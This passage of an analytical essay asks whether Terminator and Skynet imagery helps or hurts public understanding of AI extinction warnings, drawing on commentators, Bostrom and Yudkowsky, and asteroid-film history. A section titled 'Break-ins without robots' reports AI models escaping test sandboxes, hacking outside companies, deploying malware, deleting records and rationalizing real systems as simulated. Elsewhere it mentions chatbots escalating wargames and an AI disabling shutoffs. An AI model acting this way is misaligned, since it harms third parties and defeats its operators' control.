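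The Vox headline is therefore right about the first part and mostly wrong about the second. Christiano also conceded that with fast enough AI progress, his expectations would start to look more like the caricature. Skynet takes 25 days, which is much too short for the slow decline he describes but roughly what people who expect a sudden takeover have in mind.

### Break-ins without robots

During security tests, most of them in 2026, several companies' AI models broke into real outside systems. DW reported that before the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment with limited internet access. The models used substantial computing power to find a way out, then broke into Hugging Face to meet the goal of the test. In August, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) noted that OpenAI's agent had found its own way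 to the internet, whereas configuration errors had given access to the models in the Meta and Anthropic incidents. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) described a test in May in which Google's model got into three websites that it had misidentified as part of the exercise.

The most detailed account is Anthropic's published assessment of four incidents with its Claude models. The company had told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and used what it gained to enter a security company's database. It kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, although it had clear evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger hints that the surroundings were real, the model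 more readily acknowledged that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it downloaded users' data and deleted records. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that it was on the real internet, but in most reruns it carried on.

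Anthropic attributes these cases to biased reasoning and to recklessness, by which it means a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. This closely fits the Future of Life Institute's argument. The explanation doesn't depend on whether Claude was conscious, and Claude showed no wish to hurt anyone. At one point Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for something that would help with the task, which is a small, real example of instrumental convergence.

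The incidents are still a long way from Skynet. Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and some of the models tried to stop. The models also lacked the safeguards the company puts on its released products. The International AI Safety Report for 2026, which Axios cites, judged that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. The break-ins show that software can do real harm through a network while pursuing a goal in a way nobody intended, but whether such harm could grow into a catastrophe depends on what future systems can do.

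Politicians responded with proposals about software. In a letter about the Meta incident, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose incidents, warning that without them a future model might compromise critical infrastructure, financial systems or sensitive data. A reader who learned about the danger from a photograph of an android would probably not think of these measures.

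Anthropic's infographic represents Mythos 5 as a small boxy robot inside a glass dome, with a red line running out through the wall to the real internet. The robot has a body, which the real system lacks, but it carries no weapon, and the picture explains the incident quite well. A robot can symbolize software if the rest of the picture shows what the software did, which a picture of a Terminator with a gun does not.

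### Where bodies matter

People who take an AI takeover seriously sometimes talk about robot armies, generally as something an AI would acquire during the takeover. In the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Carl Shulman, who studies AI risk, described how an AI might threaten people with biological weapons, use cyberattacks to seize physical infrastructure, build "mechanical armies" and offer technology to countries that cooperated. Robots would help it to hold on to power and, as Vermeer's analysis suggests, to manage without people. An AI would have more robots to take over if armies and companies had already built them.

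Armed drones are the clearest example of a physical machine that poses a real danger. Ingram, in *Are we having the wrong nightmares about AI?*, contrasts science-fiction nightmares such as Skynet with the American government's apparent determination to have AI pilot autonomous armed drones. An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong person without any plan to take over the world, so a picture of a physical machine is a fair illustration for a story about autonomous weapons. Humanoid robots have also advanced enough that picture editors can use photographs of real ones instead of film stills. Their shape lets them use tools and buildings made for people, which would be useful to whoever controlled them, including an AI.

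In lines from *Terminator 2* that Slow Boring quotes, the android explains that a company called Cyberdyne becomes the largest supplier of military computers, and that its computers fly stealth bombers with no crew and "a perfect operational record". The military hands its defences to Skynet only after that. This is close to the second part of Christiano's account, in which AI systems gain influence by being useful until nobody can take that influence back. Real armed forces have not gone that far. VICE describes military AI as more of an analytical tool than a decision-maker so far, but it also cites Stanford University tests in which almost all the chatbots tended to escalate crises, even to the point of launching nuclear weapons.

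So the usual picture is wrong about where the danger would start, and it suggests a malice that neither the warnings nor the films' own explanation of Skynet contains. Its worst error is to imply a fight that people could win with guns. It reasonably suggests that machines might end up with the means to kill people, since control of the military is part of what Christiano feared, but the android is a poor way of showing how they would get it. The unmanned bombers come closer, because people willingly hand over control of them when they see that the bombers work.

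## Do they make warnings of extinction look like fantasy?

The trivialization argument is that science-fiction pictures make readers take warnings of AI catastrophe less seriously. This is different from the complaint that they show the wrong danger, since a picture can do that and still leave a reader worried about AI. On this view, a reader who sees the Terminator before reading the article assumes the story belongs with science fiction. Because everyone knows science fiction is invented, the reader then treats the article's claim as invented too, or at least as not worth much thought.

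The third step is the doubtful one, because people don't usually reason like that. A still from *Titanic* above an article on ferry safety would not make anyone doubt that ships sink, because readers have plenty of other reasons to believe in shipwrecks. But nobody has seen an AI wipe out a species, and many readers have come across the idea only in films. If the argument is right, it is probably because these readers have little besides films on which to base their beliefs.

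Kelsey Piper told Matthew Yglesias on *The Weeds* in 2021 that people think of *Terminator* and find the whole subject ridiculous. She rejected the comparison with the film and preferred one with the cigarette company Philip Morris.

Piper was predicting how other people would react, and Yglesias was a poor example of those people. He had seen both films dozens of times and was asking a serious question. A year later he recalled in Slow Boring that her reaction to the comparison had been "very negative" and that this had always bothered him.

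Readers of skluug's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also supported Piper. One pointed out that busy people receive many messages and have to decide quickly whether an idea deserves a hearing. If it looks silly, they never reach the arguments. The commenter thought this mattered most with machine-learning engineers and policy officials, since their jobs reward practical interests and many were already sceptical. Another said the film's silliness had been "a serious obstacle" to winning over the pragmatic majority in universities and government.

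A third commenter, who often explains AI risk to people, had found the opposite. As far as he could tell, thinking of the Terminator hadn't made the danger seem less plausible to his listeners, and most easily separated the androids and time travel from the main worry. It helped if he pointed out the differences straight away, which a photograph can't do.

The most specific anecdote is older and concerns another subject. In 2007, a commenter on an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky described giving a talk about civilization-destroying machines in space, called "berserkers" after Fred Saberhagen's novels. Some listeners didn't take the problem very seriously, although they might worry about more normal threats to humanity. The commenter concluded that one reference to science fiction makes many people regard the whole argument as science fiction. But the topic is odd, and the audience might have been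 just as doubtful without the reference.

### Did the idea come from a film?

The commenter who worried about busy officials raised a second problem, which is easy to confuse with the first. People may think that someone who warns about AI fears it because they saw it in a film. A listener could accept that an AI takeover is possible and still suspect that a particular researcher believes in it because of a film they loved as a teenager. Sam Altman's remark that fictional rogue AIs had always fascinated him gives such a listener some grounds for that suspicion.

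In her master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) argues that the hopes and fears of the technology elite often resemble science fiction, and that powerful people act on what they have seen in films. But one of her examples shows how hard it is to tell who borrowed from whom. Arthur C. Clarke developed HAL 9000 with his friend Marvin Minsky, a computer scientist who had built an early neural network, so a researcher's warning may resemble HAL because HAL was partly a researcher's idea.

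An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept it because of experiments. The origin matters more when the only support for an idea is someone's word. If an insider's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction came mostly from films, it would deserve very little weight.

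The two problems also need different solutions. A plainer picture might stop a reader from dismissing the article as science fiction. It wouldn't help with a reader who thinks the researchers' own fears come from films, because that reader needs to see their reasoning.

### Skynet in the arguments of 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted several columns that dismissed his warning, some by invoking the films. Rich Lowry's syndicated column *Will AI Destroy Humanity?*, published on 14 September, refers to Skynet throughout. Lowry compares an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly develops better AI, to the moment when Skynet becomes self-aware. He says that if America slowed its research and China did not, "we'd still get Skynet, only with Chinese characteristics". He ends by granting that science fiction is sometimes prescient, but says this doesn't mean "that we are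 living in the plot of *The Terminator*".

Lowry also has arguments that don't depend on the film. He can't see how a hostile AI would kill everyone. He says it would have to launch missiles, manufacture robots or release a virus, and that without any physical means it could presumably be unplugged. He then weakens this last point by noting in brackets that Skynet attacked after people tried to deactivate it. The Skynet references add only a tone and a last line that denies something much more specific than what Coxon claimed.

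But Lowry's column only partly trivializes the warnings. He also argues that people who have seen the film won't repeat its mistake, which treats the film as a warning that has already worked. Steven Greenhut's op-ed for the R Street Institute, published four days later, opens by saying that anyone steeped in dystopian films could easily start planning a bunker after the latest news. He assumes the films have made people more frightened.

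Other critics used the word "fantasy" for different reasons. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complained of a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", but accepted that some of what Coxon said was true. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, objected that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction would happen, he could only point to the hacking by OpenAI's model. Ball wrote that he could have made up that story himself, and that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air".

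Ball is asking for evidence, and he could have done so whatever picture accompanied the warnings. At least some of the people who call the warnings fantasy would still do so if newspapers stopped printing pictures of robots. However, these people are professional sceptics who had read the claims closely, and the trivialization argument is about people who only glance at the page.

### A study of British newspapers

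In her dissertation, Horváthová studied how science fiction gets into the text of such stories. She searched a newspaper database for British articles from the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Each had to contain a term for AI and a word or phrase such as "extinction", "doomsday", "rogue" or "existential threat". The search returned 423 articles, and she judged 196 of them, from 33 newspapers, to be relevant. She then picked five that covered the range of themes, one each from the *Daily Mail*, *The Independent*, *The Guardian*, *The Times* and Scotland's *The Herald*, and examined their wording, the people they quoted and the interests they served.

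Most of the 196 articles mentioned the risk only in passing. Even the five chosen for close reading said little about how AI might cause extinction. They tended to quote an influential person on the danger and then turn to jobs, disinformation or competition with China. Horváthová found that the articles seldom named science fiction directly, and those that did used it for opposite purposes. The *Daily Mail* used "sci-fi dystopia" to describe something that had become a reality on the battlefield. In a *Guardian* opinion piece, a novelist called the talk of extinction silly and used *Star Trek* and *Terminator 2* as good and bad examples of how to approach AI.

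She concluded that such references blur the line between fiction and what AI can do now. She worried that this makes the danger seem more real than it is, which is nearly the reverse of Piper's concern. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* raises the same concern as hers. It says the public gets "the science-fiction version of the AI story", and cites the headline "Humans Could Go Extinct When Evil Superhuman AI Robots Rise Up Like the Terminator!" In the same article, Benj Edwards, a reporter at the technology site Ars Technica, says that people who grew up watching AI take over the world on screen "have all been primed and conditioned to expect this to happen".

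The dissertation can't show who is right. Search terms like "doomsday" and "apocalypse" pick out alarming articles, so the alarm she found is partly a result of the search. Five articles are too few to show how common anything is. She studied words, not pictures or readers. She acknowledges that she began the project opposed to talk about distant apocalypses, and she recommends studying how audiences react.

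People who doubt the warnings tend to think that fiction makes the public too ready to believe them, while people who give the warnings tend to think it makes the public too reluctant. Fiction may affect different people in each of these ways, but both can't be the main effect on the same person.

### Why a film plot is not evidence

In 2002, long before the current argument, Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* described a version of the first effect, which he called good-story bias. If films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, he argued, people will overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories, because those feel familiar. Hardly any films show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor, because that "wouldn't be much fun to watch". Audiences may therefore come to think it far-fetched, even though it may be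 much more probable than a war in which heroes drive off robot warriors.

Anyone who thinks they have this bias should therefore believe a little less in exciting catastrophes and a little more in boring ones. Bostrom added that this correction might raise their estimate of the total risk, since it could add more probability to the neglected boring scenarios than it takes from the exciting ones. His whole argument was conditional, and he said the evidence about how people misjudge risks was ambiguous.

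Robot pictures might also do harm through good-story bias. A reader who finds a war against androids quite believable might reject the actual warning because it doesn't resemble science fiction enough. The slow decline Paul Christiano describes, in which people hand over one decision after another to AI systems, would make a dreary film.

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky took Bostrom's point further. He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first response was to ask if he meant something like the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. He called this mistake generalizing from fictional evidence. Correcting for a taste for heroes wouldn't fix it, because a story is not a forecast. A forecaster spreads probability over many outcomes and can say "I don't know", while an author has to choose one outcome and fill in the details. To mock the idea of a story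 written like a forecast, Yudkowsky described a spaceman whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

He also made the point in terms of information. One bit of evidence cuts the number of possibilities in half. Picking a single future out of 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and after 98 bits only four are left. So nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few possibilities worth discussing, and very little to choose among them. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is considering, without that evidence, one very detailed possibility that a screenwriter picked for other reasons.

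Yudkowsky thought people treat *Terminator* as if it had happened on another planet, and ask whether it will happen here. He didn't think they believe it outright, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of Skynet's awakening. But they argue about who would win the war, and never get to the many kinds of mind an AI might have or to what anyone could do about it. He wrote that a person who wanted to spoil the debate could hardly do better than to make everyone start by refuting *Terminator*. His essay is about films that people bring up themselves. A still at the top of an article might have the same effect, but he offered no evidence of that.

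If Yudkowsky is right, a film plot is evidence neither for nor against a forecast. An observation supports a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when it is false. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after the observation = odds before × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if it is false).

The existence of *The Terminator* (1984) is almost no evidence for or against the claim that AI will one day threaten humanity. A killer machine makes a good film whether or not real AI turns out to be dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A warning's resemblance to the film therefore shouldn't make anyone more or less worried.

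skluug would not quite accept this, because the essay argues that people write stories about AI turning on humanity precisely because AI might do so. The films and the warnings share two premises, that people may build an AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. But then the premises are doing the work. Somebody who has already considered them learns nothing extra from the fact that Cameron found them exciting.

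A close resemblance to a film can still count against a forecast in one respect, because each added detail makes the forecast less likely to come true. If a plot depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance, all five will happen only about 3% of the time. A prediction that included androids, a human resistance and a date in August would deserve very little belief. The statement that hundreds of experts signed in 2023 contains no such details. Lowry can be right that nobody is living in the plot of *The Terminator*, but this shows little about the risk of extinction.

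### Does it help to deny the likeness?

If the comparison makes the warning look silly, the obvious response is to reject the comparison, as Piper did. As skluug reconstructs the reasoning, people think the plot of *Terminator* is silly, and the speaker doesn't want them to think the same of AI risk, so the speaker says AI risk is not like *Terminator*. But people find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity, not just because of Schwarzenegger's one-liners, and the speaker believes such an extermination might happen.

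Denying the likeness to science fiction only delays the problem, because the speaker eventually has to say that machines might kill everyone. At that point, skluug argues, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is being evasive.

In *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a *Chicago Sun-Times* column from the autumn of 2026, Neil Steinberg asked Google's Gemini how AI would do it. Gemini first answered that most of the feared scenarios bear little resemblance to *The Terminator* or a surprise nuclear attack. Steinberg replied that those two were exactly what had first come to his mind, and imagined a jealous doorbell camera calling in a nuclear strike on the camera across the street.

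Gemini's answer went on to describe an AI that protects itself, gathers resources, disables its safety shutoffs and "neutralizes" any humans in its way, which is a fair summary of Skynet. Steinberg noticed the word "neutralizes", called it a classic CIA term for killing, and asked again how it would work. This is only one case, and from a comic column, but the denial didn't stop him from thinking about the film, and he wanted a mechanism.

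skluug's own advice is to admit cheerfully that the idea sounds crazy and then stand by it. Yglesias had much the same idea. In the small talk he scripts for an AI safety researcher in Slow Boring, the other person says it sounds weird, and the researcher answers, "I mean it is definitely weird."

Besides faulting the tactics of people who reject the comparison, the original essay called their reasoning "fundamentally dishonest", though not deliberately so, because in a good-faith discussion a speaker should care first about whether the message is true. skluug soon took this back in a follow-up, calling the charge too idealistic and accepting that whether one thing is "like" another is highly subjective. skluug also largely conceded the point about busy officials, that people often have to pitch an idea before there is any chance of a patient discussion and can't count on getting their full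 meaning across.

skluug and the commenter still disagreed about audiences. skluug thought that the comparison would put some people off and interest others. The commenter replied that it would put off most engineers and officials, and that they mattered more. skluug answered that making AI safe might one day need public money on the scale of green energy subsidies or even the Apollo programme, and that getting it would take a message ordinary voters could follow.

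None of this is a reason to print the photograph. The argument that denial backfires applies to someone who has been asked whether the danger is like *Terminator* and has to answer. An editor who chooses another picture hasn't denied anything, so readers won't wonder what the newspaper is hiding.

### Do warnings from the laboratories change this?

When Piper spoke in 2021, most readers could assume that only a few philosophers and enthusiasts were worried about AI. Since then, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have signed a statement about the risk of extinction, and researchers have resigned over that risk. A warning is probably harder to mistake for a film plot when it comes from the people building AI.

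The way broadcasters and politicians talked in September 2026 shows signs of this. Senator Bernie Sanders told the BBC's *Newsnight* that you would have to be a "moron" not to listen when the experts themselves were saying it. Geoffrey Hinton told the same programme that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied only, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball (2026) describes the exchange with dismay in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, and thinks journalists now assume the makers of a technology must know best.

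But Lowry and Greenhut brought up the Terminator when writing about insiders' warnings, so an insider's authority doesn't prevent the association. Ball doesn't think that authority has replaced the old stories either. He thinks the AI industry has drawn on a long history of stories about intelligent machines, which prepared the public to react as the presenter did.

Warnings from insiders also give readers a new reason for doubt, because readers who once thought the warning came from a film may now think it is an advertisement. Ball suggests that alarm can become "a kind of salesmanship", since a product that might end civilization must be very powerful, but he believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere.

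It is therefore conjecture that the laboratory heads have weakened the fantasy effect. Over the same years, hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots, and AI agents broke into real companies' systems. Either change could have made the danger seem less like fiction even if Altman and Hinton had said nothing. Researchers can't measure how readers would have reacted in 2021, but they could test whether the source matters today by showing people the same warning under the same film still, attributed either to the head of a laboratory or to somebody unknown.

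## Can a familiar film help people understand the warning?

Even if a picture of the Terminator makes some readers dismiss the warning, the film might give other people their first idea of what the warning means. Matthew Yglesias argued this in 2022, after a student who hoped to work on AI safety complained that most of his peers at a top school weren't thinking about the subject. In Slow Boring, Yglesias called Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* a better treatment of the problem than either *Terminator* film, but admitted that he had "kinda skimmed it." Most people won't read even that much of the book, so he would start with the films.

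Yglesias thinks the films also convey a point about policy. Operators who wait until a dangerous system frightens them before trying to switch it off may be too late, so they have to worry about its design before they build it. He thinks people with no technical background can learn this from the films, even though the films are poor guides to how a misaligned AI would cause harm.

Researchers who see no reason to fear misaligned AI blame the films for frightening people, and he also called their annoyance "good evidence" that worried researchers should embrace the films. It may be evidence that the films frighten people, but it doesn't show that they make people fear the right thing.

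### Accepting the comparison, then correcting it

Yglesias wrote some small talk to show how the comparison could work. A man at a social gathering learns that he is talking to an AI safety researcher, whose team wants to stop highly intelligent future computers from pursuing destructive goals. "Like the Terminator?" he asks. "Basically!" says the researcher, who immediately adds that nobody is worried about androids wandering the streets with shotguns. The worry is about Skynet, the computer system that plans the country's defence and "ends up deciding that humanity itself is the real threat".

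The man asks whether this is for real, and the researcher says the films raised a serious issue. He rejects Sarah Connor's plan to blow up the company doing the research, because "you can't kill every computer scientist in the world", and then recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The film has given the man a reason to consider a book he would never otherwise have picked up.

The researcher keeps three parts of the film: a machine with a job to do, the conclusion it reaches about people, and the scale of the disaster. He drops the androids and the heroine's plan. Yglesias likes the result partly because it separates this worry from others about AI, such as biased algorithms and lost jobs. But the researcher never corrects the film by saying that a dangerous system needn't be self-aware, or that people might have no chance of winning a war against it. He could add a sentence on each, though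 every correction makes the conversation less like small talk.

Yglesias also takes disputed policy positions. He thinks people need to build powerful systems that are safe and can stop dangerous ones. He believes an American ban on AI research would only leave the work to China, and he likes the third Terminator film because it shows that Sarah Connor merely delayed Skynet. Somebody who wants to halt AI development could use the same films to argue that she had the right aim and the wrong method. The comparison gives both sides a shared example, but it doesn't settle what anyone should do.

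A picture above a headline can't reproduce this conversation. The man in the script brings up the film himself, and within seconds he is corrected by someone who can tell whether he has understood the correction. When a newspaper uses a film still, it brings up the Terminator, perhaps to readers who weren't thinking of it. Any correction has to come from the surrounding words, and people who scroll past see only the headline.

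A headline can make a still from a film less misleading. In its headline, VICE says that the film got the AI takeover wrong and that the writer takes no comfort in this. This uses the film as a starting point and rejects its details, but keeps the danger. A still of the android would mislead less under those words than under TMZ's "Robots Will Wipe Out The Human Race". An editor could also use a different frame, such as the nuclear blast in *Terminator 2*, which shows the part of the story that Yglesias cares about. But fewer readers would recognise the film from it, and a fireball on its own suggests an article about nuclear weapons.

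### Few real disasters to compare it with

People may use films to think about AI catastrophe because they have few real examples to draw on. The cryptographer Matthew Green complained that the AI safety community seemed to consist of people worried about biased content and people "who saw Terminator too many times", and asked whether this was the limit of its vision. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, Drezner responded by pointing to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging a problem by the examples that come to mind most easily. For a flood or an epidemic, those examples are usually real. Human history has very few events that could have ended the world, and even fewer caused by new technology, so people turn to fiction.

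Experts also refer to films when they warn about AI. The investor Ian Hogarth, who co-writes an annual report on the state of AI, mentioned *Jurassic Park* in a Financial Times article warning about "God-like AI". A Wired article on Geoffrey Hinton's fears opened with the rapper Snoop Dogg asking whether we were in a movie. The best real-world comparison Drezner had seen was with gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a virus or other organism new, sometimes dangerous, abilities. But many people would need that research explained to them before the comparison could help them understand AI.

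This explains the popularity of the Terminator better than it justifies it. Examples that come to mind easily can be unrepresentative, which was Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint about reasoning from films. Drezner himself cites the researchers Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, who observed that fictional tropes prime audiences to interpret events in particular ways. This priming would help if the audience thought of Skynet taking control of the missiles, but not if they thought of the android.

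Kelsey Piper prefers a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris, which nobody can dismiss as science fiction. It suits the worry that companies will keep selling a product they know to be dangerous. But skluug objected that it would leave listeners with no idea what an AI like Philip Morris would look like, or whether it would be a big deal. The comparison also leaves out the central idea of misalignment, because cigarettes don't pursue goals of their own.

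skluug had listened to Piper's whole interview without finding a moment that might make somebody say "holy shit, this is a big deal". One reaction like that, skluug thought, might be worth more than ten listeners who found it all reasonable. The original essay gives the same reason for using the film. For skluug, the most important thing to get across about AI risk is that it matters a lot, and a famous story in which humanity is almost wiped out does this quickly.

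Aryeh Englander, one of skluug's readers, saw some sign of this when he explained the risk to people. He reported that the Terminator made it feel "more viscerally real and scary" to them, where otherwise it often seemed a curious thought experiment. He used to repeat the complaint that Skynet was nothing like the real concern, but when he first watched *Terminator 2*, he was rather embarrassed to find that it wasn't so far off. His report is encouraging, but it is one man's impression of his own conversations, where he could correct misunderstandings. His listeners may also have become more frightened without understanding the danger any better.

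Journalists and commentators still use films this way. In 2026, Fortune compared the Hugging Face break-in to Skynet, so readers could quickly understand that an AI system had acted outside its operators' control. The Blaze's *'I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.'*, which discusses Glenn Reynolds's book *Seductive AI*, calls the *Terminator* series "Hollywood's biggest red flag against the rise of AI" and raises the question of whether Skynet's future is on screen or in real life. That line conveys alarm, but it wouldn't help anyone understand how an AI might get out of control.

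In *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact*, Menadue (2017) reported that he and a colleague had found researchers in a wide range of disciplines using science fiction as common ground with the public. This shows that researchers find science fiction useful, but not that their audiences learn more from it. His main example was also the debate over autonomous weapons, where a picture of an armed machine is less misleading than it would be in a debate about software.

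### What the asteroid films changed

The best historical case for the film is an example about asteroids, which skluug borrowed from the philosopher Toby Ord. In the 2020 80,000 Hours podcast *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord said that astronomers had won support from both parties in Congress for a search for dangerous asteroids, and that two events then helped cement public interest. Comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter, and the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* "made quite a splash in the public consciousness". skluug took this as evidence that fiction can build public interest in a real danger, and thought people worried about AI were wasting a similar opportunity.

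The dates give the films a smaller part than this suggests.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1990 | A House committee directs NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids |
| July 1994 | The comet hits Jupiter, and Congress asks NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous objects |
| August 1995 | NASA sends Congress the plan but advises against starting, because of its budget |
| 11 March 1998 | Astronomers announce that a mile-wide asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, and withdraw this the next day |
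| May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | NASA tells Congress it is committed to finding 90% of near-Earth objects wider than 1 km within ten years |
| July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens, and NASA announces a new office to coordinate the search |

The astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part in many of these events, wrote in *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) that the comet turned the danger from "a theoretical curiosity" into a distinct possibility in the public mind. It left black spots as large as the Earth on Jupiter, which people could see from their gardens with small telescopes. Congress asked for its plan before the last fragments had hit. In *NEO News* (2000), the astronomer David Morrison also traced the ten-year target to a request that Congress made that week.

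The plan then stalled for almost three years. Chapman says the false alarm of March 1998 revived interest in Congress and led to new hearings in May. He places the hearings just before both films came out, but *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?*, published in The Christian Science Monitor on the day of the hearing, describes people already flocking to *Deep Impact* while they waited for *Armageddon*. The article also reports that NASA already had the 90% goal and was spending $3 million on the search that year.

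*Armageddon* therefore came too late to cause the commitment, and *Deep Impact* had been in cinemas for less than two weeks. *Asteroids* (1998), a NASA summary of the hearing, records that the agency had already doubled its search budget and that the subcommittee's chairman still criticized it for spending too little. The summary mentions no film, although one witness used the comet in *Deep Impact* to illustrate how large an object must be to threaten mass extinction. NASA (1998) announced its new office two weeks after *Armageddon* opened, but its representative had told Congress about it in May.

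The films may have helped in less direct ways. Their publicity began before they opened, and Chapman thought they were starting to "force more serious consideration" of the danger. A poll in early 1993 found that only 25% of the American public had heard of it. By October 1998 he believed few people were still unaware, though he cited no second poll, and the comet and the false alarm had also made headlines. But in June, Chapman (1998), in *Response to Congress for an NEO Action Plan*, listed several things the search needed that NASA didn't seem to have budgeted for, and in October he still knew of no concrete increase in funds since the hearing.

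Scientific accuracy doesn't seem to have mattered much for public awareness. *Deep Impact* had scientific advisers and made comparatively few errors, while *Armageddon*, with an asteroid the size of Texas, was "scientifically and technologically preposterous in almost every respect". Chapman still credited both with raising public awareness. Not every film has this effect, though. *Meteor* had appeared in 1979, and NBC had broadcast an expensive miniseries called *Asteroid* in 1997, both before the two films that Ord called the first about asteroids. Chapman gave *Meteor* a grade of C and called *Asteroid* a critical flop.

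People once laughed at warnings about asteroids too. Chapman writes of a "giggle factor" and recalls that columnists and humorists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about asteroids. Films about impacts didn't entirely end the ridicule, and they may have added a new reason for suspicion. One Associated Press reporter kept pursuing an unfounded theory that an astronomer had created a false alarm about an asteroid to promote one of the films. Much later, someone who had written a book on defending the Earth against asteroids told Scientific American that most people know about impacts from films such as *Armageddon*, but "don't really consider impacts as things that actually happen".

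Ord doubted that the success would carry over to other risks. He told 80,000 Hours that the astronomers "got a bit lucky" with the films and the comet, and that he was "not that optimistic" about repeating it. Robert Wiblin, one of his interviewers, said that nobody can easily deny what a falling rock does, whereas people can dispute the dangers of AI. Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, noted that films had already made AI look like a threat to humanity. skluug knew of Ord's doubts and replied that they were hardly a reason for people worried about AI to undermine themselves.

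That is fair, but Koehler's remark points to a difficulty, because AI got its blockbuster in 1984 and nearly four decades later skluug was still complaining that hardly anybody cared about the danger. The asteroid campaign could point to a real comet collision, and Congress responded to it within days. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to that kind of event than any film is, though it did not show a catastrophe the way the comet showed the full force of an impact.

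### Films about nuclear war and the climate

Two other disaster films offer better evidence, because researchers surveyed the public about them. In November 1983, roughly 100 million people watched ABC's broadcast of *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on the American Midwest. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans just before and just after the broadcast and found almost no shift in opinion on nuclear policy. Viewers may have learned little from the film, since most already knew that nuclear weapons existed and that a war would be terrible. Many people in 2022 had no settled idea of what AI could do, so a film might have changed their minds more easily.

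*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), in which global warming brings on an ice age within days, had clearer effects. Anthony Leiserowitz surveyed more than 500 American adults after its release and found that those who had seen it were more worried about climate change than those who hadn't. This comparison can't fully rule out that worried people were more likely to see the film.

Thomas Lowe and colleagues partly avoided that problem by questioning about 300 British filmgoers before and after they saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change but thought it less likely to cause extreme events, and they had trouble telling the science from the drama. The study measured only short-term effects, but it shows that a film can make people more worried about a danger and less willing to believe in its most dramatic form. If *The Terminator* works the same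 way, it could increase concern about AI while making extinction seem less likely, and Englander and Piper would both be partly right.

These studies tested reactions to complete films, so they provide little evidence of how a single frame above an article would affect readers. The results also apply better to a new film than to an old one that people half remember.

### What people remember afterwards

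Accepting the comparison and then correcting it works only if the listener remembers the correction. skluug conceded that somebody who hears "yes, like Terminator" will probably picture a humanoid robot trampling human skulls, not, as would be ideal, researchers working on a technical problem. Yglesias's researcher is therefore asking the other man to set aside the part of the film he probably remembers best and think instead about a part that happens mostly offscreen.

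He does at least offer a replacement. If he had said only that the danger isn't about androids, the man would be left with a picture of androids and an instruction to ignore it. But a printed film still reminds readers of the android that the correction is supposed to replace, and they may see it again with the next article about AI. Teemu Roos, who finds it hard to make people forget the Terminator, would expect them to remember the android rather than the correction.

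A simple test of this would be to explain the risk to some people with the corrected comparison and to others without any film, then ask both groups a week later to describe the danger in their own words. One of skluug's readers wanted to see such strategies tested on focus groups. Another was sceptical because he thought the main audience was fairly smart people who would read a long post and say in the comments whether the argument made sense.

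Supporters expect the film to help with voters and strangers at parties, while critics expect it to put off engineers and officials. skluug suspected that many experts hesitate to work on AI safety because it would seem strange to their friends and family, and a researcher can't explain instrumental convergence to everyone they meet. Both sides could be right. A speaker can see who is listening before deciding whether to mention the film, but a newspaper usually prints one picture for all its readers.

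Yglesias wasn't sure that reaching the mass public mattered at all. To the extent that it did, he wanted more popular fiction about the problem, though it didn't necessarily have to lecture the audience. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had already tried something more direct with the short film *Slaughterbots*. Yglesias suggested adapting Isaac Asimov's detective novel *The Caves of Steel*, whose robots obey laws that forbid them to harm people or let people come to harm.

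Specialists object that such laws wouldn't work. A robot that followed them strictly would have to interfere constantly to prevent the smallest risks, and one that followed them loosely would need human judgement to know when they applied. Yglesias thought this was a great point and a good reason to make the film, because a hit would give journalists an occasion to explain the objection, and people who had gone to see a detective story would then read about AI alignment.

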